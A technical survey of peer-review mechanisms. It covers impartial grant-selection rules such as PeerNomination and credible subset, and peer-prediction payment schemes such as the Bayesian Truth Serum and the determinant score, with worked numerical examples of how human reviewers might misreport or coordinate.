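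*PeerNomination*, by Mattei, Lev and colleagues, uses no groups, but the number of winners can vary. Suppose 90 applicants compete for 20 grants and each reviews nine others. Each reviewer's quota is 20/90 of nine, or two, so each nominates the best two of the nine. If the quota isn't a whole number, a lottery decides whether the next applicant also gets a nomination. An applicant wins if at least five of its nine reviewers nominate it. Nobody gains by marking down a rival, because one applicant's success doesn't reduce another's chances. The principal can adjust the quota to award about 20 grants on average, but its budget must be able to absorb the variation. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* describes this as giving up an exact number of winners for accuracy.

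#### Credible subset and ranking by peer value

Kurokawa and colleagues designed *credible subset* with the US National Science Foundation's pilot in mind. Each applicant reviews m others, and there are k grants.

1. Rank the applicants by average grade and take the top k.
2. Add every applicant who would have been in the top k if it had given the lowest possible grades to everyone it reviewed. Suppose there are now c applicants in the set.
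3. With probability c/(k + m), draw k winners at random from the set. Otherwise award nothing.

An applicant can push at most m rivals below itself, so c is at most k + m. Each applicant in the set wins with probability c/(k + m) × k/c, which equals k/(k + m). This probability doesn't depend on c, and whether an applicant belongs to the set doesn't depend on the grades it gives others, so the mechanism is impartial. With m = 10 reviews each and k = 100 grants, every applicant in the top 100 has a 91 per cent chance of winning a grant.

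Credible subset admits an applicant if the best rank it could get by changing its report is in the top k. The ranking-based mechanism uses the worst such rank instead. If both use average grades, an applicant's report can change its rank by at most m places, so anyone whose best possible rank is in the top k has a worst possible rank in the top k + m. If the ranking-based mechanism draws k winners from k + m tickets, it gives everyone in the credible subset a ticket and the same chance of winning as under credible subset.

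Suppose there are 20 grants, 10 reviews each, and 24 applicants in the credible subset. Credible subset then awards all 20 grants with probability 80 per cent and none otherwise. The ranking-based mechanism has 30 tickets, of which applicants hold at least 24, so it always awards at least 14 grants and awards at least 16 on average. Any applicants who hold a ticket but are not in the credible subset rank between 21st and 30th. A funder may prefer to save the money rather than fund them, but most funders would want to avoid a one-in-five chance of funding nobody.

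The difference is larger with a single prize. If 1,000 agents each review 10 others and only the top agent is in the credible subset, the principal awards the prize one time in 11. The ranking-based mechanism with 140 tickets awards it at least 93 per cent of the time, though a principal would want to draw from that many only if the top agents were nearly equal.

### Worst cases and averages

A worst-case analysis does not assume that the top agents are nearly equal. Its approximation ratio measures how badly a rule could do when the principal has no idea which ballots to expect. If the principal has definite beliefs, the optimal expected value measures how well it can do on average. These two measures can favour different rules.

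Suppose that out of 1,000 agents, 300 nominate one agent, 100 nominate a rival and the rest abstain. A random jury of 100 almost always picks the favourite unless the favourite is on the jury, so the winner has about 280 nominations on average. The permutation mechanism averages slightly fewer, about 267, because the favourite sometimes comes too early in the random order. But if only one of the 1,000 agents makes a nomination, it counts 9 per cent of the time under the jury mechanism and 50 per cent of the time under the permutation mechanism. A principal who expects broad support should choose the jury, while one who has no idea what to expect has reason to choose the permutation mechanism.

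The approximation results also measure success by nominations, which may not reflect merit. If agents tend to nominate well-known colleagues, a rule with a ratio close to 1 will reliably select somebody well known. Peer value can correct for this bias, but only if the principal knows about it. A mechanism that is optimal on average can also do very badly on reports that the principal wrongly thought unlikely.

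### Agents who know only their neighbours

In a village or a large firm, agents can judge only the people they know. Bloch and Olckers (2019), in *Friend-based Ranking*, study a principal who wants to rank everyone in a social network, where each agent wants the highest possible rank. An agent who knows two people can tell without error which should rank higher. DIC is too demanding here, even with three agents who all know each other. Bloch and Olckers therefore require honesty to be optimal when the others are honest, whatever the others know.

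They prove that the principal can then learn everything the community knows if and only if every two friends have a friend in common. A common friend can settle a dispute between two friends over who ranks higher. Without one, nobody else can compare them directly, and the other comparisons may not determine their order either. If each claims to rank higher, the principal has to put one of them first, and that agent would gain by making the claim even when it is false.

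The principal can be sure of a complete ranking only if every two agents have a common friend, whether or not they are friends themselves. The sparsest such network looks like a windmill, in which one agent at the centre knows everybody and the others form pairs. With 101 agents, it needs only 150 friendships out of a possible 5,050. The central agent compares any two of the others, and each of the others compares its partner with the central agent. But the central agent makes 4,950 of the 5,050 comparisons, so the ranking depends heavily on the assumption that nobody makes mistakes.

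Bloch and Olckers also suggest dividing a community into two groups that rank each other, for example with men ranking women and women ranking men. This produces an honest ranking of each group, but the principal has to combine the two rankings arbitrarily.

Baumann studies the easier task of finding the best agent when agents can exaggerate only within limits, as when employees must support their claims with some evidence. Suppose no claim can be more than 10 points from the truth. An agent worth 80 can claim 90, while one worth 70 can claim only 80. Hostile neighbours can rate them no lower than 70 and 60. Even if everyone lies as much as possible, the best agent still has the highest claim and the mildest criticism. This depends on the limit being similar for everyone, since an agent worth 70 who could exaggerate by 25 points could claim 95, beating the best agent's 90.

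The mechanism in the 2018 version of Baumann's paper has several equilibria. In some networks, such as a star, all of them identify the best agent, but in other networks some do not. Makihara reports that the mechanism in the 2026 version achieves its goal in every equilibrium if the distribution of values is commonly known.

### Agents who care who else wins

In the study of friends and enemies by Bloch and colleagues, agents most want to win themselves. Their second choice is for a friend to win, and their last is for an enemy to win.

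A principal who knows these relationships can rely on enemies as well as on agents who are neutral towards the people they judge, whom the previous section covered. It chooses a fallback agent, who receives the grant if nobody else qualifies. The fallback agent's enemies act as judges, and each judges only its own enemies. A judge gains nothing by falsely reporting that an enemy is not needy, because the grant will go to another of its enemies, possibly the fallback agent. This method always selects a needy agent, if there is one, as long as every pair of other agents has a common enemy who is also an enemy of the fallback agent.

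A principal who doesn't know the relationships must use a DIC mechanism that sometimes fails. Bloch and colleagues compare two. The first draws an agent at random and gives the grant to one of that agent's friends, choosing a needy friend if there is one. The agent reports honestly because it doesn't mind which friend wins. If each agent is needy with probability 30 per cent, this mechanism finds a needy recipient 83 per cent of the time when everyone has five friends, but only 30 per cent when everyone has one.

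The second mechanism draws two agents at random and lets the others vote between them. It can succeed at most 51 per cent of the time, since 49 per cent of the time neither is needy. It is therefore no better than the first if everyone has at least two friends, but it can be better if friendships are rare.

Even a principal who knows all the relationships can fail if the community is divided. Suppose that friends of friends are always friends, and so are enemies of enemies. With at least four agents, the principal can always find a needy one only if everybody is friends or the community contains at least three blocs, each with no friends or enemies outside it. In the second case, any two agents have a neutral judge in another bloc. No DIC mechanism works in a village of two hostile camps, which has no neutral judges.

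The principal doesn't need an impartial mechanism for the agents in Makihara's model, because they also benefit when the good goes to somebody who values it highly. Suppose two agents, A and B, value the good at 9 and 6. Each knows both values and also gains half of the value the other receives. If only one claims to deserve the good, that agent gets it all. If both do, each gets a third and the principal destroys the rest.

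If A claims the good, B gets 4.5 by conceding and only 3.5 by claiming it too (2 from its own third and 1.5 from A's). If B claims the good, A gets 3 by conceding and 4 by claiming it too (3 from its own third and 1 from B's). So A claims the good, B concedes, and the principal destroys nothing. The less the agents care about each other's success, the more of the good the principal must threaten to destroy. If each enjoys only a tenth of the other's value, that share is about 82 per cent.

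In a larger network, the principal applies this method to the two agents who know everybody. If only one agent knows everybody, the others can each believe that somebody they don't know is the best and will win anyway, so they see no harm in lying about the people they do know. If the principal wants to maximise the agents' total benefit instead of choosing the agent who values the good most, its aim can diverge from theirs, and Makihara shows that the same kind of guarantee then requires every agent to know every other.

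## Paying for reports on a single question that cannot be checked

Impartial rules give agents no reason to report carefully, and they can also leave agents with little to lose by colluding. Carvalho and Larson (2010) point out both problems with their own rule in *Sharing a Reward Based on Peer Evaluations*. Each member of a team divides a fixed number of points among the other members, and each member's share of a reward is proportional to the points they receive. Two members can agree to give each other all their points, and neither loses anything by doing so.

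The principal can pay for careful reports, but without ground truth it needs a way to do so that does not reward conformity.

### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed the original peer-prediction method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. Suppose a grant proposal is good or bad with equal chance. Each reviewer forms a private impression that is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A reviewer with a good impression then believes there is a 0.68 probability (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) that a second reviewer also has a good impression. A reviewer with a bad impression puts that probability at 0.32.

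The method has three steps:

1. Each reviewer reports "good" or "bad".
2. The principal turns the report into a forecast of what another reviewer will say. "Good" becomes a 68 per cent chance that the other says "good", and "bad" becomes a 32 per cent chance.
3. The principal pays the first reviewer according to how well this forecast fits the other's actual report.

The payment in step 3 must follow a *proper scoring rule*, which pays the most on average when the forecast is what the forecaster believes. One such rule is 1 − (outcome − forecast)², where the outcome is 1 if the other reviewer says "good" and 0 otherwise. If a reviewer believes the chance of "good" is p and the forecast is q, the average score is

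1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when q equals p. The table shows the scores for a reviewer with a good impression when the other reviewer is honest.

| Report | Score if the other says "good" (68%) | Score if the other says "bad" (32%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" (true) | 0.898 | 0.538 | 0.782 |
| "Bad" (false) | 0.538 | 0.898 | 0.653 |

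Lying lowers the reviewer's reward by about 0.13 on average, the square of the gap between the two forecasts. The reviewer doesn't have to calculate this, but must trust the principal to do it correctly and expect the other reviewer to be honest. The method is therefore BIC but not DIC. Lehmann (*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, 2025) notes that no method can make honesty a dominant strategy here, because the reward always depends on what others report.

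In this example, the rule pays one amount if the reports match and a smaller amount if they differ, so paying for agreement would work just as well. Paying for agreement would not work if one answer were more likely from the start. Miller and colleagues describe a product that is equally likely to be good or bad, where 85 per cent of users like a good product and 45 per cent like a bad one. A user who dislikes the product still believes there is a 54 per cent chance that the next user will like it. If the principal paid for agreement, this user would claim to like it.

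The peer-prediction method turns a report of "like" into a forecast that the next user has a 71 per cent chance of liking the product, and a report of "dislike" into a forecast of 54 per cent. Under the same scoring rule, a user who disliked the product but reports "like" earns 0.92 if the next user likes it and 0.49 otherwise. An honest report of "dislike" earns 0.78 if the next user likes it and 0.71 otherwise. The honest report earns more on average, 0.751 compared with 0.720, even though the next user will probably disagree with it.

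### What the principal has to know

To compute the forecasts, the principal needs to know the agents' *prior*, meaning what they believe before forming an impression, and how accurate their impressions are. Suppose the reviewers know that 90 per cent of proposals in their field are good, but the principal assumes that only half are. A reviewer with a bad impression then believes there is a 62 per cent chance that the next reviewer will say "good". The principal offers only two forecasts, 68 per cent for a report of "good" and 32 per cent for a report of "bad". Since 68 is closer to 62, the reviewer does best by falsely reporting "good".

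Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings. A website could count how many earlier products were liked by about 10 per cent of users, how many by about 20 per cent, and so on. If reviewers have beliefs that the principal lacks, the principal can ask for those too, ideally before the reviewers see the item.

Reviewers who know something about each other's opinions are harder to deal with. An economist on an interdisciplinary panel may have a sense of how the computer scientists will react to a proposal. If the principal asks only for the economist's own view, the economist may shade it so that it produces a better forecast of the computer scientists' views. Miller and colleagues propose asking each reviewer to rate the proposal separately from the point of view of each discipline, so that the principal can use this knowledge.

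### Paying for effort

A reviewer who has not read the proposal believes there is a 50 per cent chance that the other reviewer will say "good", and earns an average score of 0.718 whichever report they give. Reading the proposal raises the average to 0.782, a gain of about 0.065. If the principal multiplies every score by k, reading is worthwhile when 0.065k is at least the cost of the effort. For a cost of 20, k must be at least about 309.

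The principal can then subtract a fixed amount from every payment without affecting incentives. If payments cannot be negative, the least it can offer here is 111 when the two reports match and nothing when they differ. An honest reviewer earns 76 on average, nearly four times the cost of reading. The payment has to be this high because a reviewer who guesses still matches the other report half the time and earns an average of 56.

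Reviewers could instead pay each other. With three reviewers, the principal can score the first against the second, the second against the third and the third against the first. The first funds the second's payment, the second funds the third's and the third funds the first's. Nobody can affect the payment they fund, so the incentives stay the same and the principal pays nothing. But each reviewer then breaks even on average, before counting the effort of reading, and may lose money despite being honest, so reviewers would need some other reason to take part.

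### When everyone says "good"

A more serious weakness is that if all reviewers say "good" whatever they think, each scores 0.898 instead of 0.782 without having to read anything. A reviewer who said "bad" while the others said "good" would score only 0.538. Everyone saying "good" is therefore an *uninformative equilibrium*, a stable pattern of reports that carry no information.

Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that such patterns typically pay more than honesty under the original method. They modify the method for questions with two answers so that honesty pays the most. If reviewers fund each other's payments, they cannot all earn more by coordinating, but coordinating still saves them the effort of reading.

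### Asking for a prediction as well

A principal who doesn't know the prior can learn about it by asking a second question. In 2004, Dražen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, which asks respondents for their own answer and for a prediction of how many people will give each answer. With many respondents, somebody who gives answer k earns

ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + Σ_j x_j ln(y_j / x_j).

Here x_j is the share of respondents who give answer j, y_j is this respondent's prediction of that share, and ȳ_j is the geometric mean of everybody's predictions. The second term rewards accurate predictions and is zero when the prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise.

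The first term rewards answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than respondents predicted. If 40 per cent of respondents say a product is bad and the average prediction was 25 per cent, "bad" earns ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. If the other 60 per cent say "good" and the average prediction was 74 per cent, "good" earns −0.21, although it is the majority answer.

Reviewers can expect to earn more by answering honestly because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than other people do. In the example with 80 per cent accuracy, reviewers with a good impression predict that 68 per cent will say "good", while those with a bad impression predict 32 per cent. If the proposal is good and there are many honest reviewers, 80 per cent say "good", while the average prediction is 58 per cent. "Good" then earns 0.31 and "bad" earns −0.62. If the proposal is bad, the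 two scores swap. A reviewer with a good impression is 80 per cent sure that the proposal is good, so they expect to earn 0.13 by saying "good" and −0.43 by saying "bad".

The formula can fail in small groups. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three agents. One of them has a high signal and believes there is a 76 per cent chance that another agent has one too. It earns −0.45 on average if it reports honestly and 0.30 if it gives the opposite answer with the same prediction.

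This happens because the version for small groups leaves out two agents' answers in each comparison, so only one answer remains here. It also adjusts the shares to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. One "high" answer then counts as a share of two thirds, which is less than the 76 per cent predicted, so the common answer looks surprisingly rare. The number of respondents needed to avoid this problem depends on the prior, which the principal doesn't know. A respondent who predicts a share of 0 or 100 per cent can also incur an unlimited penalty.

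Experiments provide little evidence that the formula itself makes people honest. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms and found that in most tests of the serum, researchers told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining how. In one of these tests, by Weaver and Prelec, people who were asked what they would hypothetically donate said 77 per cent of their earnings, while people who had to pay gave 44 per cent. Participants who received the message about honesty said 47 per cent. The message had an effect, but it might have had the same effect with a different formula or none. Lehmann adds that the message may be untrue, since honesty earns the most only if other people are honest and the theory's assumptions hold.

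### A truth serum for small groups

Witkowski and Parkes designed a *robust* serum that works with three or more agents on questions with two possible answers. Each agent again gives an answer and predicts the share who will say "good". With three reviewers, Ann, Ben and Cal, the principal calculates Ann's payment as follows.

1. Start with Ben's prediction y, and let δ be its distance from 0 or 1, whichever is closer.
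2. If Ann says "good", raise the prediction to y + δ. If she says "bad", lower it to y − δ.
3. Treat the result as Ann's forecast of Cal's answer, and score it with the rule 1 − (outcome − forecast)².
4. Score Ann's own prediction against Cal's answer in the same way, and add the two scores.

Suppose Ann has a good impression. If Ben does too, he predicts 0.68, so δ is 0.32 and Ann's answer moves the forecast to either 1 or 0.36. If Ann knew Ben's impression as well as her own, she would believe that Cal will say "good" with probability 0.76, which is closer to 1 than to 0.36. If Ben has a bad impression, he predicts 0.32, and Ann's answer moves the forecast to either 0.64 or 0. Her belief would then be 0.50, which is closer to 0.64 than to 0. Saying "good" is better for Ann in both cases, so she doesn't need to know Ben's impression. Averaged over the two cases, her answer earns 0.754 if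 she is honest and 0.606 if she lies.

This works for any prior that Ann, Ben and Cal share, as long as impressions are informative. Ben's prediction reflects only his own impression. Adding a good impression to his would raise the estimate and adding a bad one would lower it, so Ann's belief always lies on the same side of Ben's prediction as the forecast her honest answer produces. Her two possible forecasts are equally far from Ben's prediction, so the honest one is closer to her belief. Witkowski and Parkes use the quadratic score because it always gives the closer forecast a higher expected score, which not every proper scoring rule does.

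The robust serum never requires an agent to pay, since each of the two scores lies between 0 and 1. But it has uninformative equilibria. If everyone says "good" and predicts that 100 per cent will do so, each agent earns 2, the maximum, whereas honest agents in the example earn about 1.54. With four or more agents, the principal can remove this advantage by secretly excluding one agent at random from the scoring and giving that agent whatever remains of a fixed budget. The agents' total pay is then fixed, so they cannot increase it by coordinating.

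The three methods rely on different information:

| Method | What agents report | Must the principal know the prior? | Must agents share a prior? | Agents needed | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original peer prediction | An answer | Yes | Yes | 2 or more | Any finite number |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | An answer and a prediction | No | Yes | Many, depending on the prior | Any finite number |
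| Robust serum | An answer and a prediction | No | Yes | 3 or more | 2 |

Later versions for small groups allow more than two answers. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, note that one of these also assumes that holding an opinion always makes an agent think others are more likely to hold it.

All three methods assume that respondents share a prior, which is a strong assumption for people judging their colleagues. Two reviewers with the same impression of a proposal may still disagree about how others will see it, perhaps because one thinks the field is generally weak. Lehmann notes that the original Bayesian truth serum collects enough information to test whether respondents share a prior, but found no study that reported doing so.

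### Paying people who also want the prize

We have assumed so far that reviewers care only about their payment. Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2018) observe in *Buying Private Data without Verification* that earlier work on peer prediction generally assumes this too. In their model, respondents also care about what a survey reveals about them, so payments have to outweigh the loss of privacy. When reviewers are rivals, payments have to outweigh what they could gain by misreporting to improve their own chance of winning.

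Suppose two reviewers judge a proposal by a third person, and all three are competing for a grant worth V. A reviewer has a good impression, but saying "bad" would raise that reviewer's own chance of winning by d. Under the original method with 80 per cent accuracy, the lie costs 0.13k in expected payment and gains dV. Payments therefore deter it only if

0.13k ≥ dV.

If a grant is worth 1,000 and a lie adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning it, k must be about 770. The cheapest version without negative payments gives each reviewer 277 if the two reports match and nothing otherwise, or about 190 on average. Paying ten reviewers this way would cost almost twice as much as the grant. In the nomination example at the start of this report, honesty lowered c's chance of winning the prize by 50 percentage points, and k would have to exceed 3,800 to outweigh that.

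Payments must be larger still if reviewing takes effort. If reading the proposal costs 20, a reviewer can skip it and always say "bad", which saves 20 and adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning every time. An honest reviewer says "bad" only half the time, so the shortcut is worth 20 plus half of 100, or 70. Reading and reporting honestly earns only 0.065k more than guessing, so k has to rise to about 1,080. Miller and colleagues also recognise that the principal can adjust only k, and that a k large enough to outweigh a conflict of interest may make reviewers work harder than is worthwhile.

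These calculations assume that each reviewer expects the other to be honest. Rivals have good reason to doubt this, since both gain if the third proposal looks bad. A reviewer who expects the other to say "bad" regardless earns the most by saying "bad" too. The payment then adds to the temptation to lie that it was supposed to offset, and raising k adds more.

#### Adding payments to an impartial rule

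If the allocation is impartial, d is zero, so any positive payment gives a reviewer who expects the others to be honest a reason to be honest too. The payments then only have to cover effort, so k can be 309 instead of 1,080, and the average payment falls from about 264 to 76.

The principal has to give up rules such as choosing the agent with the most nominations, but impartial rules often do nearly as well in large groups. For most principals, using an impartial rule is better than paying agents enough to outweigh the prize, especially when the prize is valuable, because the payment needed to cover effort doesn't grow with V. An experiment with Indian entrepreneurs, described below, tested payments for reports when a real grant was at stake.

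However, payments weaken the protection that impartiality provides. An agent who expects everyone else to lie is still willing to tell the truth without payments, but may strictly prefer to lie with them. If agents would have been honest anyway and the reports take little effort, paying could make the reports worse. The condition for deterring a lie still applies to agents who want to help a friend, with V as the value they place on the friend's success.

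### Sharing a reward

Carvalho and Larson combine an impartial evaluation with a payment for honesty in a single formula. In the second mechanism of their 2010 paper, n team members share a reward V. Each member predicts how many people would give each colleague a rating of 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to M. A member's *grade* is the average rating implied by the others' predictions about that member. A member's *score*, between 0 and 2, measures how well their predictions about colleagues fit the predictions of everyone else. Each member receives

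(grade + α × score) × V / ((M + 2α)n),

where α determines how much the score counts. Members cannot affect their own grade, so the score doesn't have to outweigh any gain from marking others down.

Collusion is harder to prevent. A member could offer a colleague part of the reward in return for a better rating. Carvalho and Larson prove that no such deal can benefit both if α exceeds M(n − 1)/2. With ten members, ratings up to 10 and a reward of 1,000, α must exceed 45. Each member can then receive at most 100, of which less than 10 depends on their grade. In general, the grade accounts for less than 1/n of the largest possible share. Bribery stops paying mainly because good ratings are no longer worth much, which defeats the purpose of rewarding people for their contributions. The principal also keeps some of the reward unless everyone gets the highest possible grade and score.

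Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *Sharing Rewards Among Strangers Based on Peer Evaluations*, later designed a mechanism that always distributes the whole reward and requires only ratings. It is meant for new teams, where the principal has no past ratings to estimate a prior from. Instead, they assume that members start with no informative beliefs about each other's abilities, and the principal computes its forecasts from that assumption.

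The method depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose ratings run from 1 to 10, and a member initially considers every possible distribution of ratings equally likely. After judging a colleague's work to be a 9, this member believes there is a 2/11 chance that another member will also give a 9, and a 1/11 chance of each other rating, so an 8 is no more likely than a 1. With these forecasts, a quadratic scoring rule pays one amount for an exact match and a smaller amount for anything else. Paying for agreement in this way works only among strangers, because a member who knows that a colleague has a reputation for excellent work would do better to report the rating that reputation suggests.

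A fine scale also makes honesty harder to reward. In the same example, a false rating lowers the score by only 0.017 on average with ten possible ratings, compared with 0.22 with two. To impose the same average loss on the ten-point scale, the principal would have to multiply the scores by about 13.

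## Paying for reports on many questions at once

A reviewer who calls a proposal good may have read it carefully or may call everything good. The principal cannot tell which from one report, but can from reports on several similar proposals. Careful reviewers agree more often about the same proposal than about different ones, while reviewers who always say "good" agree equally often in both cases. The principal can therefore avoid paying the latter for agreeing.

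### Subtracting blind agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a rule for questions with two possible answers. In the simplest version, Ann and Ben both judge proposal 1, only Ann judges proposal 2, and only Ben judges proposal 3.

1. Ann earns 1 if her report on proposal 1 matches Ben's.
2. She loses 1 if her report on proposal 2 matches Ben's report on proposal 3.

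Suppose again that good and bad proposals are equally common and that each reviewer's impression is right 80 per cent of the time. Honest reviewers agree about the same proposal 68 per cent of the time and about different proposals 50 per cent of the time, so Ann earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. If both reviewers always say "good", she earns 1 − 1 = 0. If only Ann does, she earns 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 on average.

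The deduction also protects unpopular opinions. In the earlier example, a user dislikes a product that most people like. Under the new rule, each report counts once towards the reward and once towards the deduction. A report of "like" matches the next user's report on the same product 54 per cent of the time and a report on another product 65 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 0.11. A report of "dislike" matches 46 per cent of the time on the same product and 35 per cent on another, for an average gain of 0.11. The principal does not need to know these percentages.

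Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. This holds even if reviewers differ in accuracy, as long as each is right more than half the time when they try. Reviewers must not be able to tell which proposals pair them with less accurate partners, because they could put less effort into those. If each proposal has any chance at all of having one trustworthy reviewer, working hard and reporting honestly is essentially the only equilibrium.

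Their analysis implies a simple formula for the average payment. If the reviewers' accuracies are p and q, and a share g of proposals is good, an honest reviewer earns

2g(1 − g) × (2p − 1) × (2q − 1).

Greater accuracy always raises a reviewer's expected payment, provided the other reviewer does better than guessing. But if 90 per cent of proposals are good, the expected payment falls from 0.18 to 0.065, because reviewers would usually agree anyway.

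The formula also gives the payments needed to motivate effort. If reading a proposal costs a reviewer 20, the principal must multiply the payments by at least 20/0.18, or about 111. An honest reviewer then earns 20 on average, compared with 76 under the cheapest single-question method, because guessing now earns nothing. However, an honest reviewer now loses 111 on 16 per cent of proposals, while the single-question method never charged anybody. If payments cannot be negative, the principal must add 111 to each, which raises the average to 131.

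### More than two answers

Subtracting blind agreement can fail when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose reviewers grade proposals as poor, fair or excellent, and two reviewers' impressions of the same proposal have these probabilities:

| | Ben: poor | Ben: fair | Ben: excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: poor** | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| **Ann: fair** | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| **Ann: excellent** | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

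Honest reviewers agree 64 per cent of the time about the same proposal and 34 per cent of the time about different ones, so they earn 0.30. If both instead report "fair" for every proposal they think is poor, the figures become 88 and 52 per cent, and they earn 0.36. They therefore earn more by hiding a distinction that the principal wants to know about.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues solve this with the *Correlated Agreement* mechanism in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016). The mechanism treats two answers as matching if they occur together more often than they would if the reviewers' impressions were unrelated. In the table, Ann's "poor" and Ben's "fair" occur together 12 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, for unrelated impressions. They therefore count as a match, and honest reviewers earn 0.36. Shnayder and colleagues prove that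 no pattern of reports earns more than honest reporting under this mechanism, and that reports made without looking at the proposals earn 0 on average.

But a reviewer who says "fair" instead of "poor" still loses nothing. For tables with this structure, Shnayder and colleagues prove that no rule for scoring pairs of answers can pay strictly more for joint honesty than for every other joint strategy, even if we leave out strategies that only relabel the answers harmlessly.

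They also checked how common the problem is, using 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. They studied 104 questions. Simple agreement was safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more. Correlated Agreement could tell all the grades apart on about half of the questions.

The principal needs to know which answers tend to occur together, but not how often. It can learn this from the reports by using half of the proposals to decide what counts as a match in the other half. Reviewers cannot gain much by distorting what the principal learns, because honest reports and the correct matches already give the highest possible average payment. But the number of proposals needed for a given precision grows with the cube of the number of possible answers.

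### Paying for information

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) restates the more general principle of which these rules are cases, which is to pay each agent the *mutual information* between their reports and a peer's. Mutual information measures how much one report reveals about another, and is zero if the two are unrelated. Exaggerating, merging grades or adding random errors cannot make a reviewer's report more informative about the peer's report than the reviewer's original impression was. If Ann replaces half of her reports with coin tosses, for example, her accuracy falls from 80 to 65 per cent and her payment under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule falls from 0.18 to 0.09.

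The principal sees a handful of reports, not the probabilities behind them, so it needs an *unbiased* estimate, one that is correct on average. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) calls such an estimate crucial for turning the principle into a payment rule that works with samples. The best-known measure, Shannon's, contains logarithms, and no fixed number of questions gives an unbiased estimate of it.

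#### The determinant score

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, uses a measure that is easier to estimate. In the example with two answers, Ann and Ben both say "good" with probability 0.34, both say "bad" with probability 0.34, and disagree in each direction with probability 0.16. Arranged as a 2-by-2 matrix, these numbers have the determinant

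0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09.

The determinant is 0 when the reports are unrelated. If Ann garbles her reports, she multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1, so its absolute value cannot grow. For example, replacing half of her reports with coin tosses multiplies it by 0.5.

The principal estimates the square of the determinant, so that reviewers with consistently opposite tastes also earn something. With two possible answers, it needs four proposals that both reviewers judge:

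1. Split the four proposals into two pairs.
2. Score each pair 1 if both reviewers call one proposal good and the other bad, and they agree on which is which. Score it −1 if they disagree on which is which, and 0 in all other cases.
3. Pay the product of the two scores.

Each pair scores 0.18 on average, which is twice the determinant. The pairs are independent, so the average payment is 0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.032. With more possible answers, the principal replaces step 2 with the determinant of a table that counts how often each pair of answers occurs.

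Kong proves that honesty is then optimal whatever strategies the other reviewers use. The principal doesn't need to know anyone's prior, and the reviewers don't need to share one. This guarantee is weaker than DIC because it assumes that each reviewer uses one strategy for all the questions and that the questions look alike in advance. Reviewers must also care only about the payment, and an honest reviewer earns nothing if nobody else makes an effort.

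The method needs twice as many questions as there are possible answers, or ten for a five-point scale. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) proves that no method with this kind of guarantee can use fewer. It also shows that if two reviewers use scales with different numbers of answers, no finite number of questions allows such a method to reward both of them.

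*Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) considers reviewers who see the whole batch before reporting. They may not treat each question separately, as Kong assumes, because they may, for instance, avoid rejecting every proposal. Honesty remains optimal for a reviewer who expects the others to judge each proposal separately. But if two reviewers both report "good, bad, good, bad" whatever they read, both pairs of proposals score 1 and each reviewer earns 1. Honest reviewers earn only 0.25 even if their impressions always agree, and about 0.03 in the example with 80 per cent accuracy.

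Kong has the principal show each reviewer the proposals in a different random order. This prevents the trick, but reviewers could restore it by sorting the proposals by title. If the principal then split the four proposals into pairs at random, the pattern would still earn 2/3 on average.

#### Correcting for a peer's mistakes

*Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) describes surrogate scoring rules, by Liu and colleagues, as extending proper scoring rules to forecasts that nobody can verify. The principal treats a peer's report as a noisy copy of the truth, estimates how often such reports are wrong, and adjusts the score so that the errors cancel on average.

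Suppose Ann forecasts an 80 per cent chance that a proposal is good. The quadratic rule from the previous section would pay her 0.96 if it is good and 0.36 if it is bad. The principal sees only Ben's report, which is wrong 20 per cent of the time. It pays Ann 1.16 if Ben says "good" and 0.16 if he says "bad". On average, she earns 0.8 × 1.16 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.96 if the proposal is good and 0.36 if it is bad. She therefore has the same incentive as if the principal could check the truth.

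Unlike mutual information, this method requires a true answer that Ben can get wrong. The principal also has to estimate Ben's error rate. If two equally accurate reviewers agree 68 per cent of the time, both could be right 80 per cent of the time or only 20 per cent, so the principal has to assume that people are usually right. The payments also vary more if Ben is often wrong. If he were right only 60 per cent of the time, Ann would have to receive either 2.16 or −0.84.

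### Agreement on the wrong thing

Reviewers can coordinate on anything they all notice without effort. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the length, formatting and grammar of an essay as examples. Suppose reviewers call a proposal good if its title begins with a letter from A to M, and half the titles do. Two reviewers then always agree about the same proposal and agree half the time about different ones. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule they earn 0.50 without reading past the titles, while honest readers earn 0.18.

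Gao and colleagues prove that no mechanism can rule this out if it relies only on reports and is not given the underlying probabilities. Reports of "good" and "bad" could describe either a proposal's quality or its title, and such a mechanism has no way to distinguish the two. If reports based on the cue have the same statistics as honest judgements of quality, they earn the same payments, and agents save the effort of reading.

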